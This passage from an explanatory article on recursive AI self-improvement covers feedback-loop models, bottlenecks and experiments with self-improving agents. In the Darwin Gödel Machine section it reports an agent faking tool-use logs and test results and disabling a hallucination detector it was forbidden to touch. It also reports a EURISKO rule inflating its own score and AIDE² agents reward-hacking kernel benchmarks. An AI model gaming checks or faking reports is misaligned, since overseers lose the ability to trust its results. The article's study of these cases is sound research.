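For example, suppose a small improvement could make later research 3% more productive, but half of this gain is lost because people cannot check all the AI's proposals. If research also becomes 2% harder, *R* is 0.5 × 3 / 2 = 0.75, and the effect of the improvement shrinks each round. If better checking preserves 80% of the gain, *R* rises to 1.2 and the effect grows, even though the AI is no more capable. In Jones's equation with AI labour, *a* is *λ* and *σ* is *β*, so *R* is *λ*/*β* if none of the gain is lost.

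In this model, fast progress is not evidence that *R* is above 1. A company that doubles its research budget may progress much faster, but the spending does not change *R* unless it changes one of the three quantities. A company with *R* slightly above 1 may appear to progress at an ordinary pace for years, because each improvement leads to another that is only slightly larger.

The length of the development cycle also limits how fast improvements can multiply. With *R* at 1.2, a small improvement can grow by at most 20% per cycle. If a cycle takes six months, the limit is 44% a year, and more research effort can't raise it unless the cycle gets shorter.

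Burtsev illustrates the model with simulations in which research becomes harder as AI approaches the limit of current methods. In the table, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that is competent across a broad range of tasks, and ASI (artificial superintelligence) means AI that is far better at them. The years count from 2026.

| Strength of feedback (*a*) | Highest *R* | Years to AGI | Years to ASI |
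|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Burtsev chose the 24 years to match surveys of experts and the other values, which nobody has measured, to show different patterns, so the dates are not forecasts. But feedback can matter even when *R* is far below 1. In the second row's simulation, feedback never becomes self-sustaining, yet ASI arrives 22 years earlier. In the rows where *R* rises above 1, it later falls back below 1 as research gets harder, but AI keeps the capabilities it gained. A new kind of model could make research easier again and start another burst.

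The threshold can also apply to a group of laboratories. Suppose each improvement at one of two laboratories leads to 0.6 further improvements there and 0.5 at the other, which copies or builds on it. Each laboratory alone has an *R* of 0.6, so its progress would fade, but together they have an *R* of 1.1, so their progress would accelerate. This supports Hanson's view that an acceleration could come from a whole community of developers instead of a single project.

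In another set of simulations, Burtsev compared secretive laboratories with an open group that shared more but put in 20% less research effort. The open group took 2.8 years to get from AGI to ASI, while the secretive laboratories took 6.1. The result depends on assumed values, but it shows why measuring each company separately could miss the threshold.

### Efficiency is not intelligence

Most of these models use efficiency in place of intelligence, so they don't need a way to measure intelligence. In *L* = *C* × *A*, a higher *A* means that more AI researchers can run on the same chips, but they aren't necessarily any better at research. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion". If a million copies of an AI could never think of a new kind of learning algorithm, a billion copies might not either.

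Ord nevertheless regards the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, because AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent and would do so whenever that helped more. The argument is reasonable if the model correctly describes how much extra labour helps. But if some discoveries require abilities that the AIs lack, *λ* could fall as the number of copies grows, and the model would be too optimistic.

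The equations also use "efficiency" in two senses. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level, but the step to *L* = *C* × *A* requires models that take less computing power to run. A discovery that halves the computing power needed for training doubles the number of AI researchers only if it also halves the computing power needed to run them.

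Even if AI gets better at research as well as cheaper, it may not improve at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help AI find better algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the economy. Only the narrow ones need to be part of the feedback loop. Suppose the loops add up to 1.1, so that algorithmic efficiency accelerates, but each 1% rise in efficiency also weakens its effect on broad abilities by 0.2%. Broad abilities accelerate only if the total is still above 1 after subtracting this loss, and 1.1 − 0.2 is 0.9. Their progress would therefore slow down while progress in algorithms sped up. This could happen if people can quickly check whether a program runs faster, but need months to find out whether business advice was good.

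Some measures can even go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before making a mistake. If its accuracy on some set of tasks reaches 100%, this time becomes infinite, although the system may be no better at anything else. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has a similar problem. A system could have an infinite time horizon, meaning perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR tests, and still be poor at learning new skills.

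### How far to trust the equation

Economists also disagree about whether Jones's equation is right. One reason to believe that ideas get harder to find is that companies need more and more research to keep improving the same product. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* points out that research need not get harder across the whole economy, because people can replace a product that has become hard to improve with a new one that is still easy to improve. The paper also raises the concern that the debate about AI has relied too heavily on Jones's approach, partly by historical accident. If AI researchers can keep moving to fresh approaches, estimates of *β* from a single technology may understate the potential for acceleration.

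The lack of agreement about the equation is especially serious because measurements alone cannot settle whether growth leads to a singularity. That depends on the whole curve, including parts that nobody has reached. Progress could accelerate for ten doublings and then fade, or fade for a while and accelerate after a new discovery. Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against it, but he recommends also tracking how the elasticity changes and how far generation times can fall. He suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

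## What could stall the feedback loop?

A company with a million AI researchers still needs chips to test their ideas, time to train new models, data to train them on, and a way to tell which changes worked. If one of these stays scarce while AI labour grows, it becomes a bottleneck. Progress can slow even if the growth equation predicts acceleration, because the equation leaves out most of these inputs.

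### Chips for testing ideas

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. Suppose a team has enough chips for 100 experiments a month and suddenly gets ten times as many AI researchers. If thinking can replace testing, the researchers discard bad ideas early and design experiments that reveal more. If every idea needs its own test, the extra researchers only add to the ideas waiting to be tested.

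Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *s*. Inputs are complements if *s* is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. The table shows how much research a company gets from more AI labour if its chips stay fixed and the two inputs start out equally important.

| AI labour | Research at *s* = 0.5 | Research at *s* = 1 | Research at *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
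| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

At *s* = 0.5, research never exceeds twice its starting level. Algorithmic progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as technology advanced, in which case human researchers could have started the acceleration without AI. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider that fairly implausible.

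They estimated *s* from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies moved a larger share of their spending towards it. Companies do this when inputs are substitutes, and the resulting estimate of *s* is 2.58.

But the models also grew, so an experiment near the size of the best current model required more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw computing power, their estimate of *s* was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

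The data cannot show which estimate is right, partly because they include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, so the second estimate is especially fragile.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10% of it went to the final training runs of released models. The rest covered experiments and other work, such as generating synthetic data. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that final runs took 12.3% of this spending at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Companies clearly value experiments highly, which makes a bottleneck plausible, but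 we can't tell from these shares whether better thinking could replace some of the experiments.

Smaller experiments might ease the bottleneck. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicted the full result, a team could run 1,000 times as many. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this raises the pace of research without changing whether it accelerates. To change that, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

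### Algorithms that need bigger training runs

Training compute could be a more serious limit. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual innovations from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of these innovations improved efficiency by about the same factor at every size tested, but together they gave less than a tenfold gain.

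The researchers then compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they trained the models to higher performance. Extrapolating to the computing power of 2023, they estimated that the switch to transformers made training 352 times more efficient. A better balance between model size and amount of data further improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7. Counted in doublings, these two changes made up 88% of the progress they could explain.

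If most gains depend on scale, a company that stops adding chips may get little from new algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *T* is training compute and *C* is capability:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

If *T* stays at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising *A* further to 1,000 adds nothing. The company might also fail to notice its best ideas, since an algorithm that works well only in large runs looks unremarkable in a small test.

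Future progress may not depend on scale this much. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million weights, so the large gains are extrapolations. Their study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Cunningham and colleagues add that companies expected to have more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that suit large runs. An AI with a fixed number of chips might look for algorithms that don't need larger runs, but nobody has shown that enough of these exist.

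### Training runs that take months

Epoch AI estimates that the final training run of GPT-4.5 took 90 to 165 days. A company that needs a 90-day run for each generation can finish at most four generations a year, even if AI does all the other work instantly. If a six-month cycle includes three months of training, doing the rest instantly would only halve the cycle.

Better algorithms can shorten a training run. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, a company could train an equally capable model in nine days instead of 90, but it would give up the more capable model it could have trained in 90 days. The company can also do more reinforcement learning without repeating pretraining. Even so, long training runs support Ord's expectation that generation times will reach some minimum.

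### Scarce data

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes the quantity of data from its quality and its coverage, meaning whether the data demonstrates a given skill at all. Quantity looks like the least serious problem for self-improvement, because better algorithms need less data to reach the same level of performance and researchers can reuse data across experiments.

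The quality of training data is harder to increase than the quantity. Companies now pay experts to demonstrate difficult work and build practice tasks from software that people have written. Once AI surpasses these experts, there is no better human work to copy, so it has to produce better examples itself, perhaps by thinking for much longer about each one. This matters because, as Epoch AI notes, most of what people have called algorithmic progress may be progress in data quality.

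Gaps in training data could also slow the loop. There is plenty of code to learn from but much less data showing how a good researcher chooses a project. Later, AI would face what Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of human posts, tutorials and programs. If an AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist, and a few AI-written papers would be a poor substitute because models need many examples to learn. AI might match people at research that uses familiar techniques, then fall behind them when using its own.

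Forethought argues that these problems would slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. If three generations would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months, and poor data makes each take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each still takes half as long as the one before. The argument depends on the slowdown staying about the same for each generation. If good data became harder to produce with every generation, progress could stop accelerating, just as it could if ideas became harder to find.

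### Power and money

More chips would ease several of these limits, but they need electricity, buildings and money. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. Spending has grown even faster at the leading companies. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and its computing bill is growing fourfold a year. If that growth continued, Anthropic would be spending more than $10 trillion a year within four years, about a third of the current US economy.

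Spending therefore has to slow down unless AI makes the economy much larger. Local opposition could slow it sooner. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 US data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after such opposition.

If a company's algorithms improve fast enough on the chips it already has, its progress can accelerate without more chips. But if the improvements help only in ever larger training runs, a shortage of power or money would stop the acceleration.

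### Work that only people can do

Extra AI labour is also less useful if people still have to do part of the research, such as deciding which ideas to pursue. If research needs every task in fixed proportions and AI can do half of them, all the people can move to the other half. Research then at most doubles, however many AIs there are. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is tenfold.

The limit is looser if doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks. With that value, AI that can do half the tasks could raise research output up to about 6-fold, and AI that can do 90% of them could raise it up to about 370-fold.

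Tadepalli finds that acceleration doesn't require AI to take over every task, as long as the share left to people keeps shrinking fast enough. But AI also has to become more efficient, because automating more tasks on the same chips leaves less computing power for each one. The rates of return on capability and efficiency must both be above 1. The estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with very wide margins of error, and both rates were above 1 in 49% of simulations.

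That figure is probably too optimistic as an overall probability, since Tadepalli leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training. The capability estimate also relies on METR's time horizon, so it treats a task as harder to automate if it takes a person longer. But choosing between two experiments may take a researcher five minutes and still be among the last things AI learns to do well.

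However, AI's judgement seems to be improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

### Knowing whether a change worked

A faster kernel is easy to check because a program can run the old and new versions on the same inputs, compare the results and time both. So an AI that is usually wrong can still make progress. If one attempt in 100 works, 500 attempts have a 99% chance of including a success, and the program will detect it.

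A slightly unreliable check can ruin this method. If 5 of 500 attempts succeed and the check passes them all, along with 5% of the failures, the agent would keep about 25 bad changes and only 5 good ones.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with running existing models efficiently than with designing new kinds of network. Efficiency gains take few resources to check, but the only sure way to learn whether a new design works in a large model may be to train a large model with it.

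Companies can use language models to check work when no exact test exists. Toner and colleagues report that developers already do this to grade solutions and in safety training. But a model may share the blind spots of the model it is judging. If a model approves its own answers and then trains on them, mistakes it can't recognise become more common each round. For example, a slight preference for long answers could make every generation more long-winded while its scores keep rising.

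An exact test can fail too, because an agent may find an easier way to pass it than fixing the problem. A coding agent could write special code for the inputs used in the tests and leave the bug in place for all others. Even without cheating, chance can make useless changes look like improvements. If an agent tries 100 useless changes and each score has a random error of about one point, the best of them will typically look about 2.5 points better than the original.

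Testing the winner again on new tasks removes most of that illusion. Forethought also points out that setting a hard problem and verifying the answer is often easier than solving it, so AI could help build better tests. Researchers provide an outside check as well, because they use the next model for real work and will notice if it is worse. This check is slower and covers fewer changes than an automatic test.

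### Low ceilings and growth spurts

Even reliable improvements can run out. A kernel that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in efficiency. Other parts of AI development have had much more room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had fallen 700-fold by 2026.

Progress on one part also stops helping once another part accounts for most of the cost. If training needs two processes with efficiencies *A*₁ and *A*₂, and their computing costs add up, the overall efficiency *A* follows from

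1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

Each fraction is a cost. Say the first process costs 10 units and the second costs 90, and AI can improve only the second.

| Second process improves | Total cost | Overall efficiency improves | Overall gain from a further 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| not yet | 100 | not yet | 0.90% |
| 2-fold | 55 | 1.8-fold | 0.82% |
| 10-fold | 19 | 5.3-fold | 0.47% |
| 100-fold | 10.9 | 9.2-fold | 0.08% |

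Suppose a system has two processes that use 10 and 90 units of resources, and only the second can become more efficient. Total use can never fall below 10 units, so overall efficiency can improve at most tenfold. Early gains in the second process carry over almost fully to the whole system and make AI better at finding the next gain, but later gains add little to either.

This can push the feedback loops from above the threshold to below it. Suppose the direct loop has a strength of 0.5 and the loop through AI capability starts at 0.9. Cunningham and colleagues also subtract a term for how quickly gains in the second process are losing their effect on overall efficiency. The total starts at 1.3, so progress accelerates. By the time the second process is ten times as efficient, the total is about 0.45 and progress is slowing. They call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

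A METR experiment gives some support to this picture. Agents that tried to speed up the training of a small language model found improvements cheaply at first but almost none after the first few thousand dollars, while returns to human labour fell much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run, so it is only suggestive. A stalled spurt can also restart if AI learns to improve the process that was holding it back.

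### Fast progress in some fields and slow progress in others

Even if AI research accelerates, broader abilities may not keep up. Results from 2026 show how uneven progress can be. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. When they tested leading agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

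These findings are compatible, and the gap between them seems to have more to do with how easily work can be checked than with originality. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but no program can check whether a research question is worth a year's work. The mathematical results also make it hard to argue that AI can only do routine work. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that one specialist found a completely new construction in OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions.

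Narrow progress could also spread to other jobs. Forethought expects AI researchers to find a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does, and that could learn other jobs from a few months of data. AlphaZero, for example, mastered both chess and Go with the same learning algorithm, even though a network trained on chess is bad at Go. This is a good reply to the view that learning each job will take decades of data collection, provided that AI research can produce such an algorithm.

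Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will set the pace of that change. For example, AI might find new medicines quickly, but clinical trials would still take years. They therefore ask how trials could become faster. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) had similarly compared AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but remained under human control.

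An AI company can adopt its own models immediately, so it can change quickly even if hospitals change slowly. But if customers take a long time to find uses for new models, less money could be available for chips.

### Which bottlenecks could stop acceleration?

| Likely effect | Bottleneck | When it has this effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stops acceleration | Experiment compute | Better thinking can't replace experiments |
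| | Training compute | New algorithms help only in larger runs, and chips stop growing |
| | Human judgement | The share of work left to people stops shrinking |
| | Verification | AI can't tell real improvements from false ones |
| | Low ceilings | AI can't improve the parts that still have room |
| Delays acceleration | Data | Producing good data adds about the same handicap each generation |
| | Long training runs | Generations can still get shorter, down to some minimum |
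| | Power and money | Software can keep improving on existing chips |
| Limits the effects | Narrow abilities | AI gets better at AI research but not at other work |
| | Human and organisational change | AI companies can go on improving models that others are slow to use |

Training compute seems the constraint most likely to stop a software-only acceleration. Forethought argues that data won't prevent an intelligence explosion, but concedes that dependence on scale "could very plausibly block" one. If algorithms improved only half as fast with training compute held constant, the ratio that determines whether progress accelerates would also halve. A ratio of 1.5, which is above the threshold for acceleration, would fall to 0.75, and progress would slow.

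## What have self-improving programs achieved?

Programs that improve themselves have existed for more than 40 years. Most recent ones edit only the scaffold around a language model, which is much quicker than training a new model, so researchers can run dozens of rounds of self-improvement and see how the gains change. It is much harder to tell whether a program that has got better at its tasks has also got better at improving itself.

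### Two early systems

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO in 1981. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "try extreme cases", and these could create, change and rate other heuristics. 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese history of self-improving AI, recounts how Lenat entered EURISKO in the national championship of Traveller, a game of space battles. The program designed fleets, simulated battles and revised its strategy after defeats. It won in 1981, and again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules.

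EURISKO gave each rule a score for usefulness, which rose when the rule made a discovery. One rule reached almost the top score without discovering anything, by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something.

EURISKO eventually stalled. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky said this happened because its improvements did not lead to enough further improvements. Lenat concluded that the program lacked general knowledge, and spent most of the rest of his career on Cyc, a hand-built collection of common-sense facts.

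The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023, applied the same idea to language models. It started as a short program that prompts a model for better versions of any code it receives and returns the version with the highest score. The researchers then gave the program its own code and judged each new version by how well it improved other programs. The program got better at this over a few rounds with GPT-4 but worse with the weaker GPT-3.5, so the loop only worked if the model was already good enough to make useful edits.

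### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but it tests changes instead of proving that they help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. They ran the following loop 80 times:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
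2. A language model reads the parent's test logs and suggests a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts some programming tasks. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score is low.

The agents could change their tools, prompts and working procedure, but not the language model, the tests or how the program picks parents.

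On SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. So nearly a third of the apparent gain on Polyglot probably came from choosing agents that happened to do well on those 50 tasks.

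The agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace a single passage of code, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. Human engineers already used similar methods, and the researchers had deliberately left the first agent basic. On SWE-bench, the best of these agents matched the best human-designed open-source agent, but not the best commercial ones.

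The gains carried over to other models and tasks. When both agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score.

Two comparison runs show where the gains came from. In one, the first agent did all the editing, so the editor never improved. This version reached 39% on SWE-bench, according to *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese overview of the research. A fixed editor therefore achieved 19 of the 30 percentage points gained, and letting the editor improve added the other 11. This is fairly good evidence of recursion, although most of the gain didn't require it.

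The other comparison run had no archive and always edited the latest version, so one bad edit hindered all the later ones. In the full system, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so a program that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that an agent that codes better will also be better at improving itself. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) gives the same reason for using one agent for both coding and self-improvement. But *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports a mismatch between agents' coding scores and their potential for self-improvement, and proposes judging an agent by how well its descendants score.

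It is also unclear how far the process could go. In *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI, which helped build the system, reports that the agents improve more with more computing power. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would keep producing gains.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to use the system to reduce hallucination, in which a model makes things up. Intelligibberish's blog post *The Bootstrap Problem* describes an agent that faked logs of tool use and test results to make its work look successful. An agent also disabled the function that detected hallucinations, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers noticed because they had kept a record of every version. As with EURISKO's rule, the program could raise its score without improving because it could access the code that produced the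 score.

### Systems that change the model

AlphaEvolve uses two Gemini models to improve programs. A fast one proposes many changes, a stronger one proposes fewer, more carefully considered ones, and an automatic test scores them all. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that AlphaEvolve made a Gemini training kernel 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by about 1%.

These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so no speedup of the kernel could have shortened training by more than that. With a 1% saving on a 90-day run, Google gets the next Gemini model about a day sooner, but the model is no better at proposing changes. The loop is real, but this gain is far too small to sustain an acceleration.

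SEAL, a system from MIT, changes a model's weights more directly. When the model receives new information, it writes a "self-edit", a plan for its own further training. The self-edit contains practice examples and can set details such as how many times to go through them. A program trains the model according to this plan, tests the result, and rewards the model for self-edits that worked, so the model can learn to write better ones.

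After two rounds of this, the model correctly answered 47% of questions about newly learned passages, up from 32.7%. Its training examples were also slightly more useful than those written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. On a set of visual puzzles, the share that a small model could learn to solve rose from 20% to 72.5% as its self-edits improved. The puzzle result is good evidence that the model got better at improving itself, at least on one kind of task.

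The reward procedure never changed, though, and it takes a lot of computation because the program has to train and test a model for every self-edit. Later updates can also make the model forget what it learned from earlier ones. SEAL's developers therefore suggest keeping most facts in an external memory and changing the weights only for lessons that should affect behaviour permanently.

Another system, R-Zero, improves the practice problems rather than the training method. One copy of a model sets problems and another solves them. The setter gets the highest reward when the solver succeeds about half the time, which keeps the problems from being too easy or too hard. A small Qwen model gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests this way, but its performance fell after a few rounds as the answers it trained on became less reliable.

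### AIDE²: eight days without human help

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco that runs two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, until it has spent a fixed amount of money. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code and keeps the new version if it gets the highest grade so far.

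The research agent sees one set of scores while it works, but it is graded on hidden test data. Its budget is also fixed, so it can't get a better grade by spending more. These rules make cheating harder than it was for EURISKO.

In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. This comparison somewhat overstates AIDE²'s achievement, because the engineers' agent was also the outer agent that proposed all the rewrites, so AIDE² benefited from their two years of work too.

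The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of progress. If all 100 versions had been equally good and their grades had varied only by chance, about four versions after the first would still have set a new high. Two repeat runs produced two and four accepted rewrites. The accepted rewrites also did not come faster over time. The first two came within six proposals, and the last took another 22.

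Results on tasks that played no part in the selection are more convincing. The final agent matched or beat Weco's human-designed one on four outside benchmarks, including weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the selection tasks. In all three runs, the improved agents found the same kind of change to the forecasting program, while the starting agent and the human-designed one each did as well at most once. However, an agent from halfway through the eight days did better than the final one on two of the four benchmarks.

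Much of the improvement came from spending the budget better. The starting agent put its whole history into most requests to the language model, so the requests kept getting longer and more expensive. The final agent sent short summaries instead, which made its requests between 7 and 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark. It also switched between five broad strategies instead of always refining its best solution. One of its new rules was meant to avoid choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but it never changed a choice in the tests.

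### Did AIDE² learn to cheat?

A program that selects agents by score could easily favour reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. To check for this, Srikanth and colleagues had the agents speed up kernels in isolation, then put the kernels into real training programs to see how much of the speed-up remained.

By this measure, the starting agent cheated in 55% of 38 cases and the final agent in 32%. The human-designed agent cheated in 39%, about three more cases than the final agent, so the two may be equally prone to cheating. The drop from the starting agent is more meaningful, but cheating in about a third of cases is still a lot for a system whose scores determine how it develops.

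The final agent also added a patch that fixed a fault in one of the programs that graded it. The program had given no marks for any test if a single test crashed. The fix was legitimate, but it shows that the agent's code could affect the grading program, and a harmful rewrite could have exploited this.

### Was the improved agent better at improving?

The outer agent stayed the same throughout the eight days. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because every accepted rewrite becomes the starting point for the next. A stricter definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI) also requires the improved agent to do better in the outer loop.

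They tested this in an "ignition test". An agent from halfway through the run took over the outer loop for 50 steps, and the researchers compared it with the human-designed agent. Both started with the same research agent to improve, and each had three runs. The average final grades were 0.780 for the AI-designed agent and 0.782 for the human-designed one. The AI-designed agent seemed to get close to its final grade after about 20 steps instead of 40, but three runs were too few to show a real difference.

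On Weco's scale, as 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 describes it, level 1 means that self-improvement is better value than human engineering, level 2 that the improved agent is better at making improvements, and level 3 that progress keeps accelerating on the same budget. Weco claims only level 1 for AIDE².

### Letting the improver rewrite itself

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that suggests what to change, and the agents could not edit it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the whole improvement procedure into the program that the agent can rewrite. A "hyperagent" has one part that does tasks and another that rewrites both parts.

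Over 100 rounds, the hyperagents learned to predict whether conferences would accept research papers and to design the rewards that train a simulated robot. Their accuracy on the papers rose from 0% to 71%. The starting score is misleading, because the first agent didn't give its answers in the required format. But when the researchers kept the improver fixed, the typical run still scored 0% after 100 rounds.

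The most direct test came next. The researchers took improvers from these runs and gave them a new job, creating agents that grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Each improver had 50 attempts and could no longer change itself. The results were as follows:

| Starting point | Typical gain in grading accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Original improver and original task agent | 0 |
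| Original improver and experienced task agent | 10 |
| Experienced improver and original task agent | 62 |
| Experienced improver and experienced task agent | 63 |

Almost all the benefit therefore came from the improver. It had learned to record scores and write notes about earlier attempts. In one note, it recorded that a change had made the agent accept 94% of papers, and it planned a correction. People had adapted a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine to the earlier tasks, but its improvers did not improve results on the new one.

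This is the clearest evidence so far that a program can learn to improve programs in general. The effect is less impressive than it looks, because the original improver was so weak that it usually failed to fix the format of the answers. The advantage also nearly disappeared in longer runs. When the hyperagents could keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds, those with experience reached 64% and those without reached 61%, a difference that could easily be chance.

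### Better improvers, shrinking gains

The best direct comparison of gains over several rounds comes from MetaRSI-v1, a system that can revise the policies by which it changes its data, scaffold and model. Liu and colleagues report a test in which two copies continued from the same point with equal budgets, one with a revised improver and the other with the old one. The copy with the revised improver gained 7.2 points in the second round, and the other gained 4.9. After five rounds, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. But the gains shrank from round to round for both copies, and the budgets did not include the resources used to revise the improver.

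A revised improver can thus be better than the old one even while progress slows. In terms of the growth equation, the improver helped, but not enough to make up for improvements getting harder to find.

The table puts the systems in order of how directly researchers tested whether the improver got better.

| System | What did the improving? | Rounds | Did the improver get better? |
|---|---|---|---|
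| EURISKO | Rules that could change each other | Many | No controlled test, and progress stalled |
| AlphaEvolve | A fixed search using Gemini models | Not comparable | No test, but Gemini's training became 1% shorter |
| SEAL | A model writing its own training plans | 2 | Yes, on the same kind of task |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Coding agents that rewrote themselves | 80 | Yes in coding, where it beat a fixed editor by 11 points |
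| Self-Taught Optimizer | A short program that rewrote itself | A few | Yes with GPT-4, no with GPT-3.5 |
| AIDE² | A fixed outer agent | 99 | No clear difference in the ignition test |
| Hyperagents | An improver that rewrote itself | 100 | Yes, even on a new task, but with little advantage in long runs |
| MetaRSI-v1 | Policies that the system could revise | 5 | Yes, but gains shrank each round |

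These results are consistent with Wu and colleagues' conclusion that systems can retain useful changes and sometimes get better at improving, but do not reliably accelerate. Liu and colleagues similarly treat the successful comparisons as evidence only about particular settings. Neither survey shows that acceleration is impossible. The experiments are short, and chance differences between runs are large enough to hide a modest effect. Most experiments also keep the language model fixed, so they do not test what may be the most powerful improvement, a better model.

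A fixed model and a fixed set of tests could also explain why experienced improvers tend to reach about the same level as others. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) presents a method for getting self-editing agents past the ceiling set by a fixed test. In Liu and colleagues' version, the evaluators evolve along with the agents. Tasks with known answers help determine when a new evaluator may replace an old one, since otherwise the agents' scores could rise just because the evaluators had become more lenient.

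## Can AI agents do AI research on their own?

In the experiments on self-improving programs, people chose the goal and wrote the test that scored each change. An agent doing research on its own would also have to find an approach worth trying, notice when it is failing, and judge whether the result matters. In 2026 tests, agents did almost all the engineering and sometimes beat people when a program could score the results. They did much worse when they had to invent a method or answer an open question.

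### Tasks that a program can score

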